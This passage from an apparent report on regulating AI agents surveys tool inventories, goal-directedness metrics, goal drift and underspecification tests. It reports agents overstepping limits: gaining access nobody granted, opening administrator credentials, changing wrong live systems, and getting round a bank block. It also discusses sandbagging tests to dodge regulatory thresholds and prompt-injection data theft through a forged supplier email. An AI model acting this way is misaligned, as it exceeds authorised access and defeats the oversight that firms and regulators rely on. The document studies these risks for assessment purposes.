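A command line or web browser takes up one row in an inventory but can replace hundreds of other tools. An agent using a browser logged in to a firm's accounts can do most of what an employee can do on those websites. Stein found that such general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of MCP downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, but the trend is a problem for regulating by tool list, as Stein acknowledges.

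Assessors also find general tools harder to identify. Six experts matched the language model's labels for generality 72% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.3, about the same as Cihon and colleagues reported for actions. For a general tool, the assessor should therefore list what the machine running it can reach, such as files, network addresses and saved passwords. For example, a command line is a fairly limited tool in a closed environment with no network and no passwords.

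### Harmless tools in combination

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) looked for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: reading outside content (which may contain planted instructions), reading private data, and sending data over the network. Of 1,360 MCP servers, 121 had the first capability, 149 the second and 89 the third, but only 2 had all three. An inspector who checked servers one at a time would rarely find all three together, but a firm could combine them by connecting one agent to three servers that each have a different one.

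The payment agent is open to a similar attack. It reads messages from strangers, its service account can edit supplier records, and it can make payments. If the agent has a way to use those editing rights, a forged email announcing a supplier's new bank details could divert every later payment meant for that supplier to a thief.

Actions can also combine to cause harm without an attacker. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking is within the budget, but together they exceed it. The assessor should therefore record limits on totals as well as on single actions, and look for dangerous chains of actions across the inventory's rows. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to permissions spread over several agents in one company, where an inventory of any single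 agent would not show the dangerous combinations.

### Inherited credentials

The purchase-order tool only reads, but it logs in with an account that can also write. An inventory compiled from tool names alone would miss the write access. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports a real case from a financial system that used agents to check customers' identities. Its tools ran under broad service accounts because the access-management system could not tie a login to a single agent's task. This was an audit problem even though nobody had misused a tool, because the agent could do more than any individual case required and no job role justified the extra access.

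Tools that run on a user's computer often have all of that user's permissions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found network functions in 1,438 and system functions, such as starting other programs, in 1,237. They treat this access as a threat, but the counts don't distinguish excessive access from access a tool needs, such as a weather tool's use of the network.

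### Tools that change after the assessment

An agent that uses MCP can fetch a server's current list of tools when it connects. The supplier can therefore add a tool, or change what an existing one does, without the firm changing any settings.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often suppliers change their servers' listings by downloading the whole public MCP registry of 21,643 servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently, for example by rewriting a description under the same identifier. 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name, which matters more for an agent that handles money. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures leave out changes to the tools themselves. An inspector therefore couldn't use the registry to find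 out how an agent's tools were defined on the day of a disputed payment.

The firm can deal with most of this by saving the tool list with its dated record of the configuration and blocking any tool that isn't on the list. It would still miss a change if a supplier altered a tool's code on the supplier's own servers and left the description the same.

### Declared and actual behaviour

MCP lets a supplier label a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels would make an inventory quick to compile, but many tools lack useful ones. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 12.9% of 98,291 tools had a label specifying, for a tool able to change something, whether the change was destructive. In the random sample from the registry, 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no safety labels. Under the MCP specification, hosts are also not to trust labels unless they trust the server.

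Written descriptions are more common but sometimes wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used language models to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. They found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools and at least one mismatch on 35% of the servers. About a quarter of the mismatches were side effects that the description left out. One tool's description said that a user would approve each order before it went to an exchange, but the code submitted the order immediately. Another tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside company. The checking software was fairly accurate, with 96% precision and 97% recall on 400 tools that people had labelled.

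Reading the code therefore improves an inventory, but how much depends on the property being checked. When Yao and colleagues ran seven hosts to check their reading of the code, they found only one discrepancy, about whether a program could pass a server's question to the user. Kraishan's scanner looked for a vaguer property, over-broad access, and only 10 of the 42 cases it flagged were real. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Running the servers exposed all nine, while code analysis caught only two, mainly because it couldn't handle JavaScript.

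*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) points out that inspecting files can show that two of them contradict each other, but not whether the agent will ever reach the contradiction or how it will respond. For the rows that matter most, the assessor should therefore try the action in a test account. For example, if the firm says the bank blocks transfers to new payees, the assessor can try to send a cent to one.

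### Rights that nobody uses

Software often has far more access than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows were over-privileged. These figures describe automated systems and user accounts in general, not AI agents specifically.

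The closest measurement for agents gives a much lower rate. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 "skills", which are downloadable packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and confirmed excessive behaviour in 6,590 (9.6%). One skill for tracking work sessions also collected the user's command history and sent its report to an outside Telegram account. The rate is lower at least partly because *SkillScope* counts actions that go beyond a skill's task, whereas the cloud figure counts unused permissions. A regulator that asks for a rate of "excess permissions" has to specify which it means.

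What counts as excess also depends on the task. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a skill that sends a report to an outside address is appropriate if the user asked for that but excessive if the user wanted a local summary. *Aletheia* (2026) tests whether a permission is needed by running a coding task with and without it and comparing the results. An assessor could test the payment agent the same way, but a permission it needs only at the end of the year would look unnecessary in a June test.

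Permissions that an agent holds but doesn't use should count towards directness of impact, because the agent could use them at any time. But if most systems have as much unused access as those cloud accounts, many will score near the top and the scores won't distinguish between them. Firms can fix this by removing the unused access, which lowers both the score and the risk.

### Reach and conduct

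Inventories suit the law because they consist mostly of facts that an inspector can verify. Two inspectors who open the bank's settings will see the same daily limit. The firm can also work out its legal position before it switches the agent on. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* argues that a deployer breaches its obligations, even before any attack, if its agent has access to tools beyond those covered by the agent's instructions for use. Whether or not courts accept that reading, a regulator could check for such access without waiting for harm.

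The main objection is that an inventory measures what an agent could do, not what it does. Of two payment agents with identical inventories, one might pay only invoices that match an order, while the other pays anything that resembles an invoice. Models do differ in how they use their access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed more than 30% of the time. *OverAct* (2026) measures how agents use their access by dividing the number of tools an agent called by the smallest number that would have done the job. Like the weighted sum, this ratio counts tools without measuring how powerful they are, so an agent that does everything through a command line could get a perfect score.

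This objection is a good reason not to use an inventory to measure goal-directedness. It is a weaker reason not to use one to measure directness of impact, which depends on whether a person stands between the agent's output and its effect. The firm decides that when it grants access and sets approval rules. An agent with unsupervised bank access acts on the world directly even if it behaves well.

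A more serious problem is that an agent may gain access that nobody granted, as Gemini did when it got into real companies' systems. An inspector can look for this by comparing the inventory with the agent's logs and with records kept by the bank and other outside systems. The logs may show only a small part of what the agent can do, but if they contain an action that no row of the inventory covers, the inventory is wrong, and so is any score calculated from it.

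## Testing goal-directedness and goal persistence by behaviour

An inventory shows what an agent can access, but not how hard it will work towards its goal. Suppose the bank rejects a transfer because a supplier left a digit off its account number. One payment agent might look through older invoices, find the full number and pay that evening, while another with identical tools leaves the invoice unpaid. The first agent may be more goal-directed, or the second may also have searched the older invoices but failed to read them. The accounts look the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the second agent was unable to pay the invoice or didn't pursue the goal.

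Assessors can't distinguish between these explanations using a success rate. If a law attached duties to goal-directedness and assessors measured it by success, the duties would fall mostly on the most competent systems.

### Comparing what an agent does with what it could do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this problem by measuring how much of its ability an agent uses:

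goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return at full use of capability − random return)

The return is the agent's average result on a task, such as the height of a tower it builds. The random return is what it would get by choosing actions at random. An agent that uses all its ability scores 1, even if that ability is modest, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means the assessor has underestimated what the agent can do.

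The tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The agent uses text commands to measure, lift and stack them. Measurements are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height, but the agent can repeat them any number of times.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Subtasks that show its capability |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
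| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and then build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia passage | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Plan and build the two towers without knowing the heights | All five |

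To estimate full capability on the two-block tower, the researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest and stacked them. The average over 10,000 simulations is what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully during the larger task as it did when measuring was its only task.

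Most of the eight models did worse than that. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers.

Everitt and colleagues checked whether the models were just worse at handling longer texts. When led through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, the Gemini models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation. The models also did not often misunderstand what to do, although on three of the tasks they needed a reminder that their first arrangement might not be the best.

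The goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but no better than other models at Plan and Execute, so its score was low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but they scored very high because they built about as well as they had when building was tested alone.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a lasting property of a model. In a separate persistence test, the agent builds a tower of 15 blocks that collapses at a set height, and the agent can then give up or start again. The results matched the goal-directedness ranking except for the Gemini models, which is a large exception because they were three of the eight models tested and two of the three most goal-directed. Using one's full ability and carrying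 on after a setback may therefore be separate properties.

Persistence is also easy to confuse with being stuck. Some weaker models repeated the same measurement because they were stuck in a loop, and a payment agent that submits a rejected transfer forty times may be too. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about a hundred. Such runs were rare for the newer models, but they could be the most informative ones in a test of persistence.

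Encouragement had a moderate effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when its system prompt urged it to "really go for it" and worse ones when the prompt said its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated capability. A deployer could therefore lower a measured score by adding one discouraging sentence, though the agent would then do its job worse.

The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are out of date. They also tried reasoning models, which agents now commonly use, but could not test them systematically because the models often invented the simulator's replies. No replication on newer models appears to have been published.

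### How the capability estimate moves the score

The formula depends on the return at full capability, which nobody observes directly. Suppose random actions earn 10 points on a task, the agent earns 15, and a law imposes a duty at a score of 0.6.

| Estimated return at full capability | Goal-directedness | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5/7 = 0.71 | Yes |
| 18 | 5/8 = 0.63 | Yes |
| 20 | 5/10 = 0.50 | No |

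The agent's behaviour on the task is the same in every row. If it did badly on the subtasks, whether by accident or on purpose, the assessor would underestimate its capability and give the agent a higher score. A provider that wanted to avoid the duty would want its agent to do as well as possible on the subtasks or underperform on the full task. With capability at 18, earning 14 points instead of 15 would lower the agent's score from 0.63 to 0.50 and free the provider from the duty. Deliberate failure on the subtasks would be useful only if a high score were an advantage, for example in a contract that required an agent to make full use of its abilities.

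Small errors in the capability estimate matter most when random behaviour does nearly as well as the best behaviour. With three blocks of 5 to 10 cm, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm and a tower of the two tallest averages 16.25 cm. An error of 0.25 cm in the capability estimate is a fifth of that difference. With five blocks, the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm, so the same error is a tenth of the difference.

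The choice of subtasks can also change the score. Suppose that, when tested on each subtask separately, the payment agent matches 95% of invoices to the right order and enters 95% of transfers correctly. If these errors are independent, an agent using its full ability would pay about 90% of invoices correctly. Random actions would pay almost none, so if the agent actually pays 81%, it scores about 0.90. But another assessor might add a third subtask, getting missing details from suppliers, at which the agent succeeds 90% of the time. The expected result then falls to about 81%, and the same agent scores about 1. Everitt and colleagues accept that a task can have several valid breakdowns, so a legal test would have to prescribe one.

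### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Everitt and colleagues know the goal because they write it into the prompt, but an assessor may not. For example, the firm might suspect that its agent is delaying payments to keep the bank balance high, although nobody told it to.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming a goal instead of random choice:

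MEG = the maximum over π* of the average of Σ [log π*(decision | situation) − log(1/number of options)]

π* is a hypothetical agent that pursues the goal with a given level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The assessor tries every level and keeps the one at which π* best predicts the real system's decisions. The sum runs over all of those decisions.

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. A prediction that gives each side a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

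Whether an MEG score of 0.19 is fair depends on why the mouse goes wrong. If its nose is right only 80% of the time, the mouse is using all the ability it has and would score 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure, even though its MEG is little more than a quarter of the maximum. Everitt and colleagues criticise MEG for treating a lack of skill as a lack of goal-directedness.

MEG's scale would also cause problems in a statute. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a mouse that made ten such choices would score about 1.9 without being any more determined. A legal threshold would therefore have to be a share of the maximum. A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because its behaviour is equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

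If the goal is unknown, the assessor specifies which outcomes it might concern, such as the bank balance, and looks for the goal with the highest MEG. A computer search may miss the best candidate, so the result is a lower bound. The choice of outcomes matters even more. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, a system that always does the same thing in the same situation can appear fully goal-directed towards those actions, which is uninformative. The assessor will also miss the agent's delays if the outcomes leave out the bank balance.

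One theorem in the paper shows that if an agent's decisions affect next year's balance only through this month's balance, an agent that steers towards next year's balance will appear at least as goal-directed towards this month's. An assessor could then detect the long-term goal without waiting a year.

An assessor cannot calculate MEG from logs alone, because the calculation also involves trying out other ways of behaving in the same environment. For the payment agent, that would require a realistic simulation of the bank and the suppliers. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a grid of 40 squares and warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems.

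Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes comparing a system with an ideal agent instead:

M(F, A) = m(s(R_F), s(R_A))

R_F is the reward the system behaves as if it were maximising, and R_A is the ideal agent's reward. The function s puts both into a standard form, removing differences that don't affect behaviour, and m measures the distance between them. A small M indicates a highly agentic system. The ideal agent balances curiosity, which leads it to seek situations it predicts badly, with empowerment, which leads it to keep many options open and their results predictable.

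This measure assumes the most about the goal, because the assessor must already have recovered the system's whole reward function. Kapelko reports no tests on AI models and does not specify which distance to use, so two assessors could calculate different numbers from the same rewards. The ideal is also debatable, because an agent that persistently did nothing but pay invoices would show little curiosity and might therefore count as barely agentic.

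### Goal drift over long runs

A payment agent works every night, so an assessor also needs to know whether it will still be pursuing the same goal after weeks of work. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* with a simulated investment fund. The agent might be told to minimise the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Emails and news stories then push it towards profit without ordering it to change its goal. In another version, the agent has to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size and then return to cutting emissions by itself.

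Arike and colleagues calculate two scores:

- drift through action = share of the available budget invested in line with the goal in an undisturbed run − the same share in the test run
- drift through inaction = share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks in the test run − the same share in an undisturbed run

Negative results count as zero. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in low-emission companies when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift through action is 0.2.

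With an ordinary prompt and profit as the goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 through action. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to pursue only that goal, reduced drift significantly in every case. The models differed more clearly after a detour through another goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal almost perfectly even after 64 trading periods and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 periods. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action, because agents bought the right stocks but kept the wrong ones. A test that measured only agents' actions would therefore miss the larger form of drift.

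The length of the text was probably not the main cause of the drift, because most drift scores fell sharply when the researchers replaced the detour with meaningless filler of equal length. Agents seem to drift because they copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although the evidence for this was mostly not statistically significant.

Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare future models, because the best agent already found it too easy. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that concern, finding that all the newer models it tested showed almost no drift over 30 trading periods under the original pressure. But when those models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, many of them continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the fund experiments. In a simulated emergency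 room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, most models recovered well from the same kind of bad start.

A drift score therefore describes a model together with its task and history. If the firm gave a new payment agent its predecessor's records, a test without those records might not predict the new agent's behaviour.

Some apparent goal drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only after Menon and colleagues clarified in the prompt that the budget included stocks the fund already held. An assessor could easily have blamed the agent for the ambiguity.

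Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The researchers count this as a failure to adopt the new goal, but it is also persistence in the ordinary sense, and it would worry a legislator concerned about hard-to-redirect agents more than drift would. A rule about goal persistence would have to specify whether it means the goal the agent was first given or the one it was given most recently.

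An easier test is to count how often an agent mentions its goal. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) did this for 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini referred explicitly to the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Models gained more territory on turns with such references (5.2 on average, against 4.1), but this comparison pools all the models, so it may show only that Gemini played well. Gemini is unlikely to have pursued victory 146 times as much as GPT-5.1 did, so the count probably depends largely on writing style, which a line in the prompt could change.

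### Looking inside the model

An agent's failures would be easier to interpret if an assessor could see how the agent represented its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model had to reach a target on grids with walls. It made more wrong moves on larger and denser grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions.

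The researchers then trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a model's internal activations, to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. These maps were right for about 70% of squares and showed the agent and the target in roughly the right places. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the errors came from the model representing the grid inaccurately, rather than from failing to pursue the target.

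An assessor needs that distinction, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many moves would match by chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the target, so a wrong move can fit an inaccurate map by chance. The reconstructed maps also matched the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grids did (82.5% against about 87%). Arghal and colleagues got a better match when they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the target, but allowing more positions makes more moves count as right. When they altered the activations at the points the probe uses, one layer at a time, the model's moves didn't change. The probe may therefore recover a map that the model doesn't use to choose its moves.

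The study also includes a distraction test. When a key opened a door on the way to the target, the model fetched it and reached the target every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An assessor could test the payment agent similarly by putting a tempting but irrelevant request in the invoice inbox.

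*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a model acts on the internal signals researchers read. The researchers studied an open coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, as it wrote programs with several steps. The outputs of 122 of its attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, indicated which step it would write next. Three tokens before the model began a step, a description drawn from these heads matched that step at least 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the signal into the model as it wrote a program in another programming language, it usually wrote the same operation in that language's syntax.

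The model seems to have reread the task in the prompt as it worked and compared it with the code written so far. It didn't hold its goal in a lasting internal state. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the task description, the model switched to a different step about 94% of the time. This suggests that goal persistence depends partly on the scaffold software. If that software trims old text to save money and removes the original instructions, a model that works this way may lose its goal.

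The method is much weaker outside code. When the model had to infer a simple rule from examples, the descriptions named the rule only 36.2% of the time on average. Models of this size also didn't reliably keep to a goal when obstacles arose, so the study mainly concerns persistence over time rather than after setbacks. Blocking the 122 heads from reading the task barely affected the model's work, because other heads could do the same job. An inspector who monitored a fixed set of heads could therefore miss a goal the model was pursuing through others.

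### Two proposals for regulators

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a score for *functional intentionality*, meaning how far a system behaves as if it had intentions, whether or not it has a mind. They argue the score is needed because a very autonomous system can cause harm through a chain of actions that no person chose or foresaw. A court may then be unable to find the required intent in the developer or the user, and the system itself can't be liable. They want systems with higher scores to get more oversight before such a case arises.

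An assessor gives the system 0 to 4 points each for purpose, foresight, volition (starting things by itself), temporal commitment and coherence, and takes the average. The average determines one of five levels:

| Average | Level |
|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | IL0 |
| 1.0 to below 2.0 | IL1 |
| 2.0 to below 3.0 | IL2 |
| 3.0 to below 3.6 | IL3 |
| 3.6 and above | IL4 |

The profile could be useful to designers, who can change one property at a time, for instance by limiting an agent's memory to reduce its temporal commitment. But it is fragile as a legal score. Chiappetta and Mahari's example, a system that drafts and revises contracts, scores about 3.0, the bottom of IL3. If another assessor gave it one point less for foresight, its average would fall to 2.8, which is in IL2. The average also lets high scores make up for a low one. A system that scored 0 for volition and full marks for everything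 else would average 3.2 and reach IL3, although it never starts anything by itself.

Ability also affects the result, because a more capable model will usually foresee more consequences and contradict itself less. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that they have not validated the score, that nobody has tested whether raters agree, and that a system could behave differently when it is being evaluated. Holding organisations responsible without a score, as the UK's data protection regulator does for personal data, is a simpler answer to their worry about responsibility.

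*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes training linear probes to measure preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence from a model's activations. Matching "agency sliders" would push the activations towards a chosen value between −1 and 1 while the model runs. Regulators could then require tests before release, set limits for particular industries and impose a ceiling on all systems. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings.

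This approach is attractive because an agent's activations may be harder to disguise than its answers. A bank supervisor could also, in principle, lower an agent's persistence without making it worse at arithmetic. But Boddy and Joseph haven't tested any of this, and later experiments give reasons for caution. Arghal and colleagues found that linear probes reconstructed their grids far less accurately than more complex probes did (39% of squares against 76% on grids of one size). The spare pathways in Sen Sharma and colleagues' model suggest that a slider acting on one signal might leave other signals in place. However, neither study tried to measure agency as a general property, so the sliders might work better than these results suggest.

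The proposal is also wrong to look for independent operation inside the model, because the model's activations wouldn't show whether a transfer needs a signature. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of a model whose weights are secret, so the firm would have to rely on its provider's reading or on an assessor with special access.

### Readiness as a legal threshold

Nobody knows the full error of any of these scores. Everitt and colleagues give 95% intervals, but these cover only chance variation between runs. They don't include errors from mistaken assumptions about capability or the effect of choosing different subtasks. On two of the four tasks, the intervals were also too wide to establish whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short of full goal-directedness.

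The tasks, which involved blocks, small grids, short programs and a fictional fund, are also very different from work in an accounts department. The researchers mostly used simple scaffolds, although a deployed agent's scaffold can change its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues would ideally want hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields before treating goal-directedness as a robust property with predictive power.

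Different measures agree poorly where they have been compared. Menon and colleagues gave agents one goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one in a user message, expecting agents that kept to the system prompt's goal to also resist drift. Qwen3-235B came third in this test, behind the two GPT-5 models, but drifted easily in several others. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models usually obeyed the user but resisted drift better. Nobody appears to have tested the same agents with Everitt and colleagues' tasks, MEG, a drift test and a probe to see whether the rankings match.

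There is no agreed cut-off either. Chiappetta and Mahari call their thresholds provisional, and the other measures have none. A sensible cut-off would require evidence that agents above a certain score cause more harm, which none of these studies provides.

For now, a goal-directedness score shouldn't trigger a legal duty by itself. It could still be useful once a simpler criterion has triggered the duty, such as the agent's power to make payments without approval. The firm could run the same tasks whenever its vendor replaced the model, and investigate if the agent became much more or less persistent. The score wouldn't have to be correct on an absolute scale for this comparison, as long as the test stayed the same.

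An assessor can also test for the conduct that worries the legislator, without calculating a general score. For the payment agent, the test bank could reject ten transfers for different reasons, and the assessor would record whether the agent stopped and reported the problem, tried again or looked for a way round the block. If it paid through an account that nobody had authorised it to use, the assessor wouldn't need an estimate of its capability, because the agent would have shown that it both could and would get round the block. If it stopped, the result would again be ambiguous, because the agent might have respected the limit or just not found a way past it, and a more capable model in the same scaffold might find one.

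## Scoring underspecification and self-initiated action

Underspecification, in Chan and colleagues' sense, is a property of an instruction and a system together. A payment agent that stops when the bank rejects a transfer may be following instructions. The firm might have given it ten steps, one of which is to stop and tell the clerk if a payment fails, and the agent would then score low on underspecification. If the firm had written only "keep our suppliers paid on time", the same agent would have had to decide what to do when a payment failed, and it would score high.

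Scoring underspecification is manageable if the instruction rarely changes. The payment agent's goal is in its system prompt, so an assessor can list the decisions involved in paying an invoice (which account to use, what to do about a duplicate, when to pay) and count how many the prompt settles. A general office agent gets a new instruction with every request, so an assessor could instead ask whether it can work from a vague instruction, how it responds when details are missing, or how much people leave to it in practice.

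### A minimum test from documents

The AI Agent Index's minimum of three tool calls is easy to apply, because an assessor can check it from public documents. Staufer and colleagues required products to make these calls when given a high-level task without step-by-step instructions.

The test is also easy to pass. The payment agent makes three calls to process one invoice, opening the message, looking up the order and sending the transfer. It would make the same three calls if the firm had prescribed each of them, so the count alone doesn't show how much the instruction left open. The test can screen out spell-checkers but can't rank the systems that pass.

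### Removing details from a task

A controlled test starts with a complete instruction, removes a detail or makes it ambiguous, and records whether the agent asks, guesses or stops. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 48 tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared folder. Each task had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent may open) were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs.

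With complete instructions, agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. The incomplete versions gave these results:

| What was wrong with the instruction | Agent asked a question | Agent finished the task | Agent kept to the intended constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% |
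| Missing context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

Agents asked for clarification most often when the goal was missing, but still in fewer than a third of runs. When constraints were missing, they rarely asked. They finished about as many of those tasks as with the complete instruction, but in 95% of runs they did something that the complete instruction would have ruled out. In one task, an agent left a file of administrator credentials alone under the complete instruction but opened it when the instruction didn't forbid it. Such behavior shows how an agent uses the freedom that a careless instruction gives it, though breaking an unstated rule isn't disobedience. If the firm forgot to tell its payment agent to have new suppliers checked, it shouldn't count on the agent to ask.

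A single asking rate would hide this difference between goals and constraints. It would also depend on the scaffold. DeepSeek's v4-pro model asked in 3.0% of runs in the OpenClaw scaffold and 47.3% in NullClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 19.4% in OpenClaw to 10.5% in NullClaw. Most of the variation between scaffolds came from NullClaw, and without it, asking rates varied more between models than between scaffolds.

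In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on software and server maintenance, with approval of individual actions switched off. Their 2,208 prompts varied how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely the user identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. When the prompt named the target exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the prompt used a phrase like "the old one", which could refer to several objects, that share fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% the agent changed a wrong object. Agents acted almost as often on shared or live systems (64.0% of runs), where a mistake could do more damage, as on contained ones (65.5%).

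Agents that don't act may have asked a question, refused, or only described what they would do. Ji and colleagues had a language model sort these cases, and a human annotator who independently labelled 100 of them agreed with it on 85. Seven of the 15 disagreements involved unclear cases, and without those kappa was 0.86. Assessors can therefore probably tell asking from merely stopping, which they need to do because both can leave a task unfinished. In one of Huang and colleagues' pairings of model and scaffold, 112 runs with a missing goal stayed within the constraints but left the task unfinished, and the agent had asked a question in 55 of them.

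It is less obvious how to score these responses. Because Chan and colleagues' definition depends on whether a system can *achieve* the goal, an agent that guesses correctly would outscore one that guesses wrongly. Capability would therefore affect the score, as it would in Feng and colleagues' proposed test. An assessor can keep capability separate by recording whether the agent went ahead without asking and, as a second measure, whether it did what the user intended.

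### Which gaps matter to which agent

Whether an instruction has a gap also depends on the agent. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removed details from office, software and tool-use tasks, then ran agents on the altered tasks to find out which details mattered. It called a removal benign if the agents reliably worked out what was missing. For example, an agent can manage without a file name if it looks in the folder and finds only one file. More capable models may fill more of these gaps, so an assessor would have to recheck the test as models improve.

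How often a model asks questions also depends on the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in 79% of runs on simulated office tasks but in only 11% on software bugs, so its rate on software bugs would have been a poor guide to its rate on office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% to 97% of runs, depending on the set of tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0% to 50%.

Adding a passage about the user to the prompt also changed how often Sonnet 4.5 asked questions. Across 300 runs, it asked 186 questions with the original prompt, 266 when the prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The assessor therefore has to keep in the prompt the deployer's own wording about when to ask.

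Providers can also change the asking rate. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. They propose a training method that rewards a model for asking at the right time and for asking questions that recover the missing information. A provider's update could therefore change how often the payment agent asks, even if the firm changed none of its settings.

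Scoring agents by how many questions they ask also rewards pointless questions. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design, in which a simulated user holds a fixed list of facts that the agent lacks and reveals them only in reply to a relevant question. A program can then check which facts the agent asked for. The 516 tasks also include requests that turn out to be impossible and purchases that need approval, for example because the price has gone up.

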